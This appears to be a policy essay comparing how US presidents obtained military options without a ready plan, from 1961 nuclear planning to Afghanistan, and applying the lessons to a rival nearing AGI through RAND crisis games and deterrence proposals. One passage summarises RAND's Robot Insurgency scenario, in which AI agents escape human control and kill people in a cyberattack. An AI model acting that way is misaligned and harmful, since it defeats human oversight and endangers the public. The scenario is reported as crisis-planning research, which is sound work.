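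These were real technical obstacles, much like those on the railways in 1914. Lemnitzer's other reasons were judgments about the enemy and his own forces. He doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on military targets alone from an attack on everything, and he thought that too many options would confuse American forces under attack. Kaysen complained that the planners expected the Soviets to bomb cities whatever the United States did, so they never asked whether American restraint might change Soviet behaviour.

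Lemnitzer said that Kennedy could spare most targets in eastern Europe and could order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many of them were near cities. Fallout would still kill many millions, so sparing the cities would not save most of the people in them.

On 19 September, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of Kaysen's memo that calls SIOP-62 a "rigid, all-purpose plan" (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*). The same day, Taylor sent Lemnitzer a list of questions that almost certainly reflected Kennedy's concerns, including whether an attack could leave out cities or China and whether a small first strike was possible. Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence", and that more flexibility would have to wait for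 forces that could survive a Soviet attack. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), that left Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack.

Six days later, and six weeks after Kaysen had sent his memo, Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Kaysen recalled that McNamara later had his staff refine the calculation, but bomber crews could not have flown a mission from a calculation alone.

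The episode is only a weak test of whether a determined president could have got a smaller plan, because Kennedy seems to have sent questions instead of the order Kaysen had drafted for him. That order demanded alternatives "as a matter of the utmost urgency" and a progress report by 25 September. Asking a general whether something is possible invites him to explain why it is difficult, whereas an order with a deadline at least obliges the staff to try.

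### Four thousand combinations and no small attack

McNamara did get a revised plan, SIOP-63. The Joint Chiefs issued the guidance for it on 27 October 1961, and the Omaha staff took eight months to write the plan, which took effect on 1 August 1962. It had five main options, two of which avoided cities. Presidents could also withhold attacks on particular countries or leave out some forces. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that these choices allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action.

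Bendor and Hammond are therefore right that routines can be recombined, but recombining them would not have given a president a small strike, because every block in SIOP-63 was large. A decade later, the *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, found that the smallest option in recent versions of the plan still used 2,500 warheads.

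### Nixon's wait for limited options

On 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration, President Nixon heard a briefing on the current version of the plan. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* quotes an official who said it "appalled" him. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, asked the Pentagon for "smaller packages" that might persuade the Soviets to stop a conflict before it became an all-out war.

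The Joint Chiefs answered that small strikes would weaken the whole plan. If the United States hit a few missile bases, the Soviets might launch their most vulnerable weapons rather than lose them, and destroy American forces that the rest of the plan required. Kissinger scrawled "What does this mean?" across the top of the reply, which the National Security Archive (2005) published. He visited the Strategic Air Command in Omaha in March 1970 to learn more. Its head reported afterwards that the briefers had deliberately avoided certain parts of the plan.

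Air Force officers and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, were already studying selective nuclear strikes. They had no support at the top of the Pentagon, and it is unclear whether Kissinger ever heard about their work. Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger raised the "horror strategy" with him in July 1970 and asked for a study.

The work sped up in 1972, partly because the United States was about to sign an agreement limiting missile defenses. It had been deploying thousands of warheads to overwhelm Soviet defenses, and planners would have to find new targets for those warheads anyway. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. By the middle of the year, the panel had proposed adding selective and limited attacks to the existing massive ones.

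An interagency study followed in 1973. When officials discussed it that August, the director of the Joint Staff said expanding the options would take up to two years. Kissinger told the military to start at once, as though Nixon had already signed the directive. The Watergate scandal and war in the Middle East delayed the signature until 17 January 1974, almost five years after the first briefing.

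National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) ordered planners to develop a wide range of limited nuclear options. In *Nuclear Policy*, his memo recommending the directive, Kissinger told Nixon that no president had ever given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear war and that the Joint Chiefs alone had developed the national options. He exaggerated, since Eisenhower had approved the mix of targets and the required chance of hitting them. Kissinger's draft called for the first limited options within three months.

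The limited options that NSDM-242 ordered took years to produce. The Pentagon's detailed guidance of April 1974 described them only in general terms. "They can't do it," Kissinger told a group of arms-control experts in mid-1975, complaining that the plan was still the same. The revised plan, SIOP-5, was ready in early 1976, about two years after the directive, and still consisted mainly of large attacks. Burr dates the first usable limited options to the late 1970s and early 1980s. A Carter-era review published by the National Security Archive lists limited options that the forces could execute by then, but notes that the government had still not done everything NSDM-242 ordered.

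Some of the delay came from serious doubts about the idea. R. Jack Smith, a senior CIA official, thought people would probably react irrationally once nuclear weapons started landing. Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, feared the new policy came close to treating nuclear weapons as routine. If they were right, the officials who resisted Kissinger were giving him good advice.

Planners could also blame the White House for the lack of limited options. In April 1973 the head of the Strategic Air Command said that designing them would require a presidential directive, which Nixon had not issued. The 1973 study found that the planning system could already generate limited attacks but lacked national guidance to do so. Nixon issued a directive in January 1974, but planners still produced mostly large options over the next two years. Allison's view of routines explains those two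 years better than it explains the previous five.

### Afghanistan, September 2001

When al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon had options for hitting the group with missiles, aircraft and raids. It had no plan for invading Afghanistan, where the Taliban government sheltered al-Qaeda's leaders, and nobody had asked its planners for one. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that hardly anyone in Washington had thought an invasion conceivable before the attacks.

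George Tenet, the director of the CIA, brought President George W. Bush a proposal two days later. CIA teams would enter Afghanistan, join the local armed groups already fighting the Taliban, and work alongside American special forces. Bush later told the Commission that this had been a turning point in his thinking.

On 15 September Bush met his advisers at Camp David. In *Bush at War* (2002), the journalist Bob Woodward describes three military options that General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented there. The first was a cruise missile strike, the second added several days of bombing, and the third added ground troops as well. The third was the least developed because the military had no bases next to Afghanistan and would need at least ten to twelve days to get the first soldiers in. Bush regarded missiles alone as a gesture.

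The CIA could offer more because it had already spent years on the problem. Clinton's officials had turned to it for options against al-Qaeda, and from 1999 its officers visited Ahmad Shah Massoud several times. He was the main commander of the Northern Alliance, the largest armed opposition to the Taliban. The officers knew his lieutenants, his landing strips and what he lacked. In December 2000 the agency's counterterrorism staff wrote a paper on what they would do with more money and fewer restrictions, including large-scale help for Massoud. The outgoing administration did not act on the paper. Al-Qaeda had Massoud killed on 9 September 2001, but his organization survived.

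The proposal of 13 September was based on a draft that the CIA already had before the attacks and the White House had not taken up. The attacks removed the political objections to it. This fits the planners' view well, except that the useful preparation had taken place outside the Defense Department and nobody had called it a war plan.

General Tommy Franks, who ran Central Command, took a full campaign plan to Bush on 21 September. The first CIA team flew into northern Afghanistan on 26 September with several million dollars in cash. American and British forces began bombing on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks. The first Army Special Forces teams joined the Northern Alliance on 19 October and directed air strikes while Afghan fighters advanced, some of them on horseback. Kabul fell on 13 November.

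The combination was new, but most of its parts already existed. Special Forces soldiers train to work with foreign irregulars, and bomber crews had practised dropping satellite-guided bombs on coordinates supplied by others. The Americans did not have to create an army on the ground, because the Northern Alliance already had one and wanted to defeat the same enemy.

Planning for what would follow the Taliban lagged well behind the military planning. According to Woodward, Bush asked who would run the country only a few days before the bombing started. The Northern Alliance took Kabul before its rivals had agreed on a government. The Bonn conference, which chose Hamid Karzai as interim leader, opened two weeks later.

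Using few American troops made the campaign fast but weakened it in December, when Osama bin Laden was probably in the caves at Tora Bora, near the Pakistani border. A Senate committee's staff later found that fewer than 100 American commandos were there, that commanders had turned down requests for more troops, and that the Afghan militias and Pakistani forces did not close the escape routes. Franks argued that a large American force would have taken too long to arrive and might have turned Afghans against the United States. He may have been right about the time, but a plan to block the escape routes with American troops would have been easier to write in October than in the first week of December.

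### Afghanistan, autumn 2009

In 2009 President Obama had plenty of plans for the war in Afghanistan, but he thought they were all much the same. He had already sent about 21,000 more troops when General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander there, reported on 30 August that the war was going badly. McChrystal then offered three sizes of reinforcement: roughly 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 troops. The option of 40,000 was the one left, because the armed forces could not find 85,000 troops while so many units were in Iraq, and the smallest force would mostly have trained Afghan soldiers.

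Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower campaign against al-Qaeda. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, drafted a version with about 20,000 troops. In *Obama's Wars* (2010), Woodward reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, at first refused to send it to the White House because he thought it would fail. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, suggested sending about 30,000 and asking allies to make up some of the difference.

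Obama had a list of four troop options when he met his advisers on 11 November. By Woodward's account, he complained that they had really given him only one, because he considered two of the four unrealistic and the other two nearly identical. He also disliked the schedule, under which the troops would arrive slowly and stay for years.

Obama and his staff then wrote the terms themselves, in an unusually detailed document of about six pages. It set the number of additional troops at 30,000, brought their arrival forward to the summer of 2010, and fixed July 2011 as the date when withdrawals would begin. It limited the aim to weakening the Taliban instead of defeating them everywhere, and ruled out a nationwide counterinsurgency campaign. On 29 November Obama called in Gates, Mullen and General David Petraeus, the head of Central Command, and asked each whether he could support it. All three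 said they could. Obama announced the decision on 1 December.

This is close to what Krasner would expect of a president who pays attention. Obama named the change he wanted, set dates and made the generals commit themselves in person. Yet he sent three-quarters of the number of troops McChrystal had most wanted, in the same kinds of units, to fight largely the same campaign. The number came from his defense secretary. The White House set the goal and the timetable, which civilians can do without a military staff, but it did not produce a different way of fighting.

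Cartwright's proposal for 20,000 troops was the closest thing to an alternative, but it never received the months of staff work that McChrystal's had. Mullen may have been right that it would fail. Obama could not easily judge, because the officers who thought it would fail were also the ones whose staffs could have developed it. Sending more troops also did not solve two problems that worried many of his advisers: the Taliban's refuge in Pakistan and the weakness of Karzai's government. Karl Eikenberry, the American ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, warned in November that Karzai was not an adequate partner.

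### Times and authors compared

| Case | Time taken | Who wrote the option | What they built it from | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear strike, 1961 | Weeks for a sketch, with no usable plan when the deadline lapsed | Kaysen and Rowen, civilian officials | Intelligence estimates and existing bombers | Routes, exercises, the location of some missiles |
| Limited nuclear options, 1969–76 | Five years to a directive, seven to a revised plan | Kissinger's staff and the Foster panel, then military planners | The existing SIOP and newly available warheads | Attacks small enough to serve as a signal |
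| Afghanistan, 2001 | Two days to a proposal, 26 to the first strikes | The CIA, then Central Command | Contacts with the Northern Alliance, special forces, air power | A successor government, troops to close the border |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | Three months in all, 18 days after Obama's complaint | Gates for the number, the White House for the terms | Brigades already available for deployment | A smaller campaign worked out in equal detail |

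Allison predicted that organizations without a suitable program would search near the problem and settle on something close to what they already did. The Joint Chiefs did this at Camp David, where they had missile and bombing options ready but only an outline for ground troops. McChrystal's staff offered three versions of the same campaign that differed only in size. When the Omaha planners were ordered to produce small attacks, they rearranged large ones. Even the CIA proposed an expanded version of its existing work with Massoud.

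The 2001 campaign is harder for Allison to explain, because he expected organizations to be slow when cooperating in unfamiliar ways. This campaign took less than a month to begin and removed the Taliban from power about two months later. Only a few hundred Americans were on the ground, so the campaign does not contradict his claim that programs matter most in large operations, but it suggests that a president can sometimes avoid a large operation.

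In each case the less familiar idea came from outside the staff that normally wrote the plans. Leaders could use it sooner if the outsiders did not need that staff's help. Kaysen needed the Omaha planners, because only they could work out routes and timings for his bombers. The CIA had its own officers, money and Afghan contacts, so it could start before Central Command was ready. Obama needed the Army only to move brigades it already knew how to move. Unlike the planners of the strike on Fordow, none of them had to wait for a new weapon.

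Urgency also made a difference. After 11 September, no agency could easily tell the president that his request was unwise or needed further study. Nixon never urgently needed a small nuclear option, and Khrushchev withdrew his Berlin deadline before Kennedy needed to know how quickly the Omaha staff could prepare Kaysen's raid.

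## What a president could do if a rival neared AGI and no plan was ready

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though there is no agreed threshold. The United States has published no plan for what it would do if a rival, most likely China, seemed about to build it. A secret plan may exist, or a commander may have been told to write one, but the public cannot know because the Pentagon shows its war plans to very few people. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before a public hearing on advanced AI in March 2025, lawmakers met privately with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA. Military organizations were evidently following the technology, but the meeting does not show that they had a plan to stop a rival from getting it.

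Without a plan, the president would be in a position rather like George W. Bush's in September 2001, but facing an opponent with nuclear weapons. The president might also have very little time. In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul said China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, according to Defense One (2026). But staffs can spend a year or more on the movement schedule for one detailed war plan, and Nixon's request for small nuclear options took seven years to produce even a revised plan.

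If McCaul is right, an American company will probably have reached AGI, or come very close, by the time a Chinese one does, unless China makes an unexpected breakthrough. The president would then have to decide what to do about both American and Chinese labs in the same week.

### Why the plan is hard to write

A war plan specifies the event that triggers it. Troops massing near a frontier are easy to photograph, and even in 1914 Berlin confirmed Russia's general mobilization within 18 hours. There may be no such clear sign of AGI. Experts whose views were summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the concept of AGI is contested. They thought the dangers would grow gradually as AI systems became better at reasoning, acting on their own and doing research.

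Computing power is probably the easiest thing to watch from outside. Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips in large data centers that use a lot of electricity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. But Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gave reasons to doubt such thresholds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

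A compute threshold can quickly become outdated, as a rough calculation shows. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 chips need just under four months for 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, then two years later the same chips could finish the run in 13 days. It would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger an alarm set at 10²⁶.

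*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the internet forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the company's models, so the strongest may have used more. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A president could therefore learn something about China's capacity by watching data centers, but much less about how close a particular lab was to AGI.

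The labs have better measures of their own models. One is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in using loss. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in ability.

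Even people who can test a model directly are finding it harder to say what it can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, outsiders cannot see what is going on inside American labs. An intelligence agency studying a Chinese lab would be unlikely to have any such measurements.

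Poor measures produce false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in any given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is within months of AGI. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years when a rival is that close, but also in 10 percent of the years when none is. True alarms then come in 4.5 percent of all years and false ones in 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three are false. Even with fairly good agencies, a president who attacked in response to an alarm would probably be attacking a rival that was not close to AGI.

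The goal is in dispute as well. A president might want to prevent a Chinese AGI altogether, delay it, bargain for limits on both sides, or make sure the United States could live with it. These goals require different forces and different messages to Beijing. A three-month delay, for instance, could be valuable, but only if the president had a use for the time. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe the debate over AGI strategy as polarized and want to turn it towards concrete strategies.

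Nobody can predict with much confidence what an attack would achieve. It could destroy chips and buildings, but the researchers would keep their knowledge, and a lab can store copies of its work elsewhere. If a rival halfway through a four-month training run lost half its chips but none of its saved progress, the remaining two months of work would take four. The attack would delay the run by two months, or less if the rival took chips from other projects. An early American estimate of the delay from bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was also only a few months.

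Bombing data centers to stop AGI might even make Chinese leaders want it more, by convincing them that it is important. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington research institute where he now works. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

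### RAND's crisis games

The best public evidence on how officials might behave in such a crisis comes from the RAND Corporation's "Day After AGI" exercises. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, reported 52 runs in the previous year, using nine scenarios. RAND's scenarios include Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise.

In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They need no preparation. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have supplied, and they recommend a response to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

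The scenario closest to a rival nearing AGI is Two Moonshots, which six groups played. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the results. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

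Players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company had what it claimed. They often proposed helping American labs with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the labs access to classified data. They also argued about what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

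How much time players thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to gain a decisive advantage favored a more aggressive response, though not necessarily a military attack. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, including the reviews in which people check whether assumptions are reasonable. Yet the case for hurrying depended on an assumption that other players disputed.

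The Robot Insurgency scenario concerned an AI that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, which began in the spring of 2025. Players first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

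The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They recognized that the United States could hardly do both. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before such a crisis. Players also wanted a detailed response plan, but indicated that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities it would require.

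A president who heard that a Chinese lab was close to AGI could face the same difficulty. If the lab was losing control of its system, an attack might injure or distract the people best able to contain it.

### How much the games can show

Few of the players had ever advised a president. Of the 50 people who played in the four Robot Insurgency runs, seven were current or former principals (the most senior officials), ten had served on government staffs, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one person with government experience and 11 analysts. RAND also looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may well take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet does.

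The finding that players wanted plans is weaker than it seems. RAND set up the exercises partly to discover which "playbooks" the government needs, and its notetakers recorded both the plans that players requested and those that the discussion only implied. Players who knew of a classified plan could not have mentioned it. They also had two hours to make their recommendations, and risked nothing by making drastic ones.

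RAND's designers gave the players a list of options, which a president without a plan would lack. The games therefore provide little evidence of how long real staffs would need to write such a list or what they would leave out.

The simulations are better at showing which questions hold people up. Groups with quite different members kept asking who was responsible, whether a technical claim was true and how much time was left. The government could work on answering those questions now, whatever one thinks of the players' recommendations. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues suggested giving future players a prepared playbook to criticize. Comparing groups with and without a playbook would be a much better test of whether a plan changes what people choose.

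### Proposals for preparing

Joel Predd, who helped write both RAND reports, argued for advance planning in a 2025 paper, "Riding the Coming Wave". Smith and colleagues cite it for the view that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. Policy will more likely develop through crises, but officials can still prepare for them.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes, and had to scramble. The argument benefits from hindsight, since officials also see many forces that never lead to a crisis. The rushed planning of September 2001 also produced a workable campaign in under a month, because the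 CIA already had contacts in Afghanistan. That suggests preparing things that would be useful under many plans, such as contacts and ways to check technical claims, before writing a detailed plan for one event.

Stokes's proposal is more modest than the news coverage suggested. One of his nine recommendations is that the government run an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centers. Stokes does discuss strikes, but *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

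Participants in an exercise on when to intervene could conclude that the United States never should. Stokes seems to allow for that, because he also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. In the CNAS report, he divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Even a good exercise on the second phase might then not help a president recognize it.

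In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a theory of deterrence. As Delaney summarizes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They will therefore stop a rival that races towards it, with cyberattacks on its data centers or even physical strikes. Each government expects this sabotage, so none makes a bid for dominance, a result that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to nuclear deterrence. They think sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists.

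For such a threat to work, the rival has to know which step would bring an attack, believe that the attack would succeed, and trust that it won't be attacked if it stops short of that step. Nuclear deterrence was simpler in one respect, because a nuclear attack could not be mistaken for ordinary business, while a bid for superintelligence may look much like a company training its next product. The theory also applies to threats against the United States. As long as American companies lead, China has the stronger reason to threaten sabotage, and an American president is more likely to need a plan for responding to such a threat than for making one.

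Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy that does not depend on threats to stop a rival. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should instead make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missiles on submarines illustrate the parallel. An enemy could not destroy them in a surprise attack, so their owner had less reason to fire first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for making resilience central to AI competition.

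Rideout has a large practical advantage because most of its measures would be useful even if the warning about China turned out to be false. It would fail if the first country to build AGI could quickly overcome any defense. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost. The presumption is sensible, but it comes from the history of other technologies, and people who expect AGI to improve itself rapidly will not accept the comparison. The choice between intervening and riding it out depends mostly on which side is right.

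### Whether a plan makes an attack likelier

Critics can object that a president who had a plan for attacking a rival's AI program might use it. Some of Carl Kaysen's colleagues raised the same objection to his plan for a small nuclear strike in 1961. Planning can also cause trouble before a president sees the plan. To write a serious one, agencies would have to watch particular sites closely and perhaps enter their computer networks. Chinese officials who discovered this could reasonably take it for the start of an attack. They might hide their AI work, speed it up, or prepare to strike American data centers in return. A leak from the Pentagon could have much the same effect.

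Supporters of planning reply that improvising would be worse. A president who had no plan but believed that China was three months from permanent dominance might order an attack anyway. Staffs would then have to assemble it from whatever was available, with little time to consider how China would respond. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of its research is that crisis plans must be in place long before a crisis begins. The center behind the paper is devoted to preparing for AGI and so was likely to reach that conclusion, but the years of work that went into the Fordow strike support it.

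Which danger is greater depends on what presidents do when they have no plan. When they lacked a suitable military option, Kennedy (on Berlin), Clinton (on al-Qaeda) and George W. Bush (on Darfur) held back or chose a smaller action, which supports the critics. But none of them thought a rival was about to win permanently, the belief that made some Two Moonshots players want to bypass normal procedures.

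Some preparation would satisfy both sides. Officials could decide in advance what evidence a president should demand before considering force, and who outside the agencies should check it. They could also draft a proposal for Beijing. Such a plan would contain no list of targets and would probably make a mistaken attack less likely.

### An illustration of the first week

Suppose that on a Monday, intelligence agencies tell the president, with moderate confidence, that a Chinese lab expects to have, within three months, a system that can do nearly all the work of an AI researcher. American labs are at about the same stage. The government has no plan, and the president asks for options by Friday.

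| Measures | What staffs could offer by Friday | What would need new work |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Tighter export controls on chips, sanctions on the lab and its suppliers | Anything likely to slow the lab within three months |
| Diplomatic | A call to China's leader, talks with allies, use of any existing AI channel | A proposal whose terms both countries could check |
| Intelligence | More collection on the lab, a review of the evidence by outside experts | A reliable test of how close the lab is |
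| Military | A higher alert level, movements of ships and aircraft, an outline of a strike | An estimate of the delay, and a way to end the fighting |
| Defensive | Warnings to utilities and banks, better security at American labs | Backup systems and secure communications |

The most familiar measures are economic. The United States already restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so lawyers could tighten the rules quickly. But chips already in China would keep running, so new export controls would do little in three months. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and favors the controls, calls the existing ones very successful. It says Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes and illicit copying of American models' capabilities. American companies could step up their search for customers who are copying their models, perhaps within days.

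The president could call Beijing on the first day. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met there in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Deciding what to ask for would be harder. China would probably refuse to stop unless American labs stopped too. Each government would want proof that the other had complied, and four days would be too short for diplomats to design a way to check, since the labs themselves have trouble measuring their models.

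Better intelligence would improve every other option. Intelligence agencies could start by examining why the lab expects to reach AGI soon, since developers often misjudge their own schedules and may exaggerate to raise money. The agencies might also propose a covert operation to disrupt the lab's work. Such operations usually depend on access gained earlier, so this option would be available in the first week only if an agency had begun preparing it long before, perhaps for another purpose.

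Planners could quickly outline an air or missile strike, because data centers are large, fixed buildings and armed forces have long had procedures for attacking such targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That precedent is limited, because Iran was already at war and the data centers were in small neighbouring states, whereas an American strike on China would start a war with a nuclear power.

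The outline would also leave out where the important work was taking place and how soon the lab could resume it, which the president would most need to know. Staff officers could probably name buildings by Friday, but not answer either question with any confidence. The Air Force had a similar problem in October 1962 with the missiles in Cuba that nobody had found. Allison would still expect the strike to be the most detailed option on Friday, because it is closest to what the armed forces already do.

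The defensive measures would be worth taking even if the warning was false. Players in Robot Insurgency called such steps "no-regret" options, and among them they included stronger cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and military communications. Some measures could begin on Monday afternoon, but replacing vulnerable systems would take far longer than three months, so the president would rely mainly on what earlier administrations had built.

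By Friday the president could have called Beijing, started the defensive measures and set dates for better answers on the rest. The outline of a strike would still be available the following week, but calling Beijing would be much harder after a strike. Advisers who believed in a decisive first-mover advantage would object that each week of waiting used up a twelfth of the time left. That would be true if the three-month estimate was correct, but nobody would know by Friday whether it was.

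## Who would write the options against a rival's AGI

If a president asked for military options against a Chinese lab, the formal planning system would send the request to a combatant command. But the commands lack much of the information the president would need, such as how close the lab is to AGI and how long an attack would delay it. Intelligence agencies, the National Security Council staff, the Commerce Department and AI companies each know part of it, and each would probably suggest a different kind of option.

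### The combatant commands

Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes China, would plan any air strike, blockade or movement of forces. Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, would work on deterring Chinese retaliation. Cyber Command would plan attacks on the lab's networks.

Their staffs know the targets, the Chinese defenses and the condition of their own forces, but they know much less about how a lab trains a model or where it keeps copies. Stopping a rival's AI program by force would be a preventive attack by definition, so Sagan's reasons for expecting officers to favor such attacks apply here.

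Cyber Command could offer a smaller option if it already had access to the lab's networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the act requires Cyber Command's commander to establish new planning processes. In mid-2026 the commander was General Joshua Rudd, who also directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

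The NSA also has a growing role in judging American models. A June 2026 executive order lets its director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, a group that places technical experts in federal offices. Developers can then share these models with the government before release. Rudd was therefore probably better placed than any other officer to compare a Chinese lab with American ones, but would have been both judging the evidence and proposing the attack.

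### The intelligence agencies

In June 2026 President Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain instructions on a rival's AGI that the public text lacks.

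The CIA can carry out covert operations with the president's approval, and in 2001 it had a proposal for Afghanistan before the military did. Against a rival's AGI lab, it would probably suggest recruiting researchers or sabotaging equipment. A president could deny involvement in such an operation and stop it more easily than an air campaign, though it might achieve little in three months.

Officials already disagree about how far China is behind in AI. A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in May put the gap at 6 to 12 months, while Representative McCaul put it at 3 to 5 in July. They may have been measuring different things. An agency that had given the president one of these estimates and proposed an operation based on it would find the estimate awkward to revise.

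### The National Security Council staff

The council's staff work directly for the president. They can call the departments together, notice that an option is missing and ask for it, but they command no forces. They would probably write a package setting out what to demand of Beijing, what to threaten and when to stop, much like the terms Obama's White House wrote for Afghanistan in 2009.

Their influence on AI policy seemed limited in 2026. Horizon cites reporting that the council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June executive order, which gives the council no role. But Trump's memorandum asks the national security adviser to review several documents. Marco Rubio held that post while serving as secretary of state, which left him less time for each job but made it easier to present diplomatic options alongside military ones.

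The staff would also need to know what the president wanted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Trump had not explained his objectives when discussing AI, and that some Chinese officials were privately talking about forms of arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former council official, said they seemed more interested in limiting AI than in limiting nuclear weapons. A staff that included diplomats might follow this up, but a command's target planners would have no reason to.

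### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department has legal powers that it can use without military forces. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, which until recently dealt mainly with chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the department used these controls to restrict foreign access to a particular American AI model, according to Horizon. Its options would be new rules and licenses, which a president could order quickly and withdraw as part of a bargain.

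The department also includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities and has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. CAISI could question a weak intelligence estimate, but it probably couldn't get an unreleased Chinese model to test.

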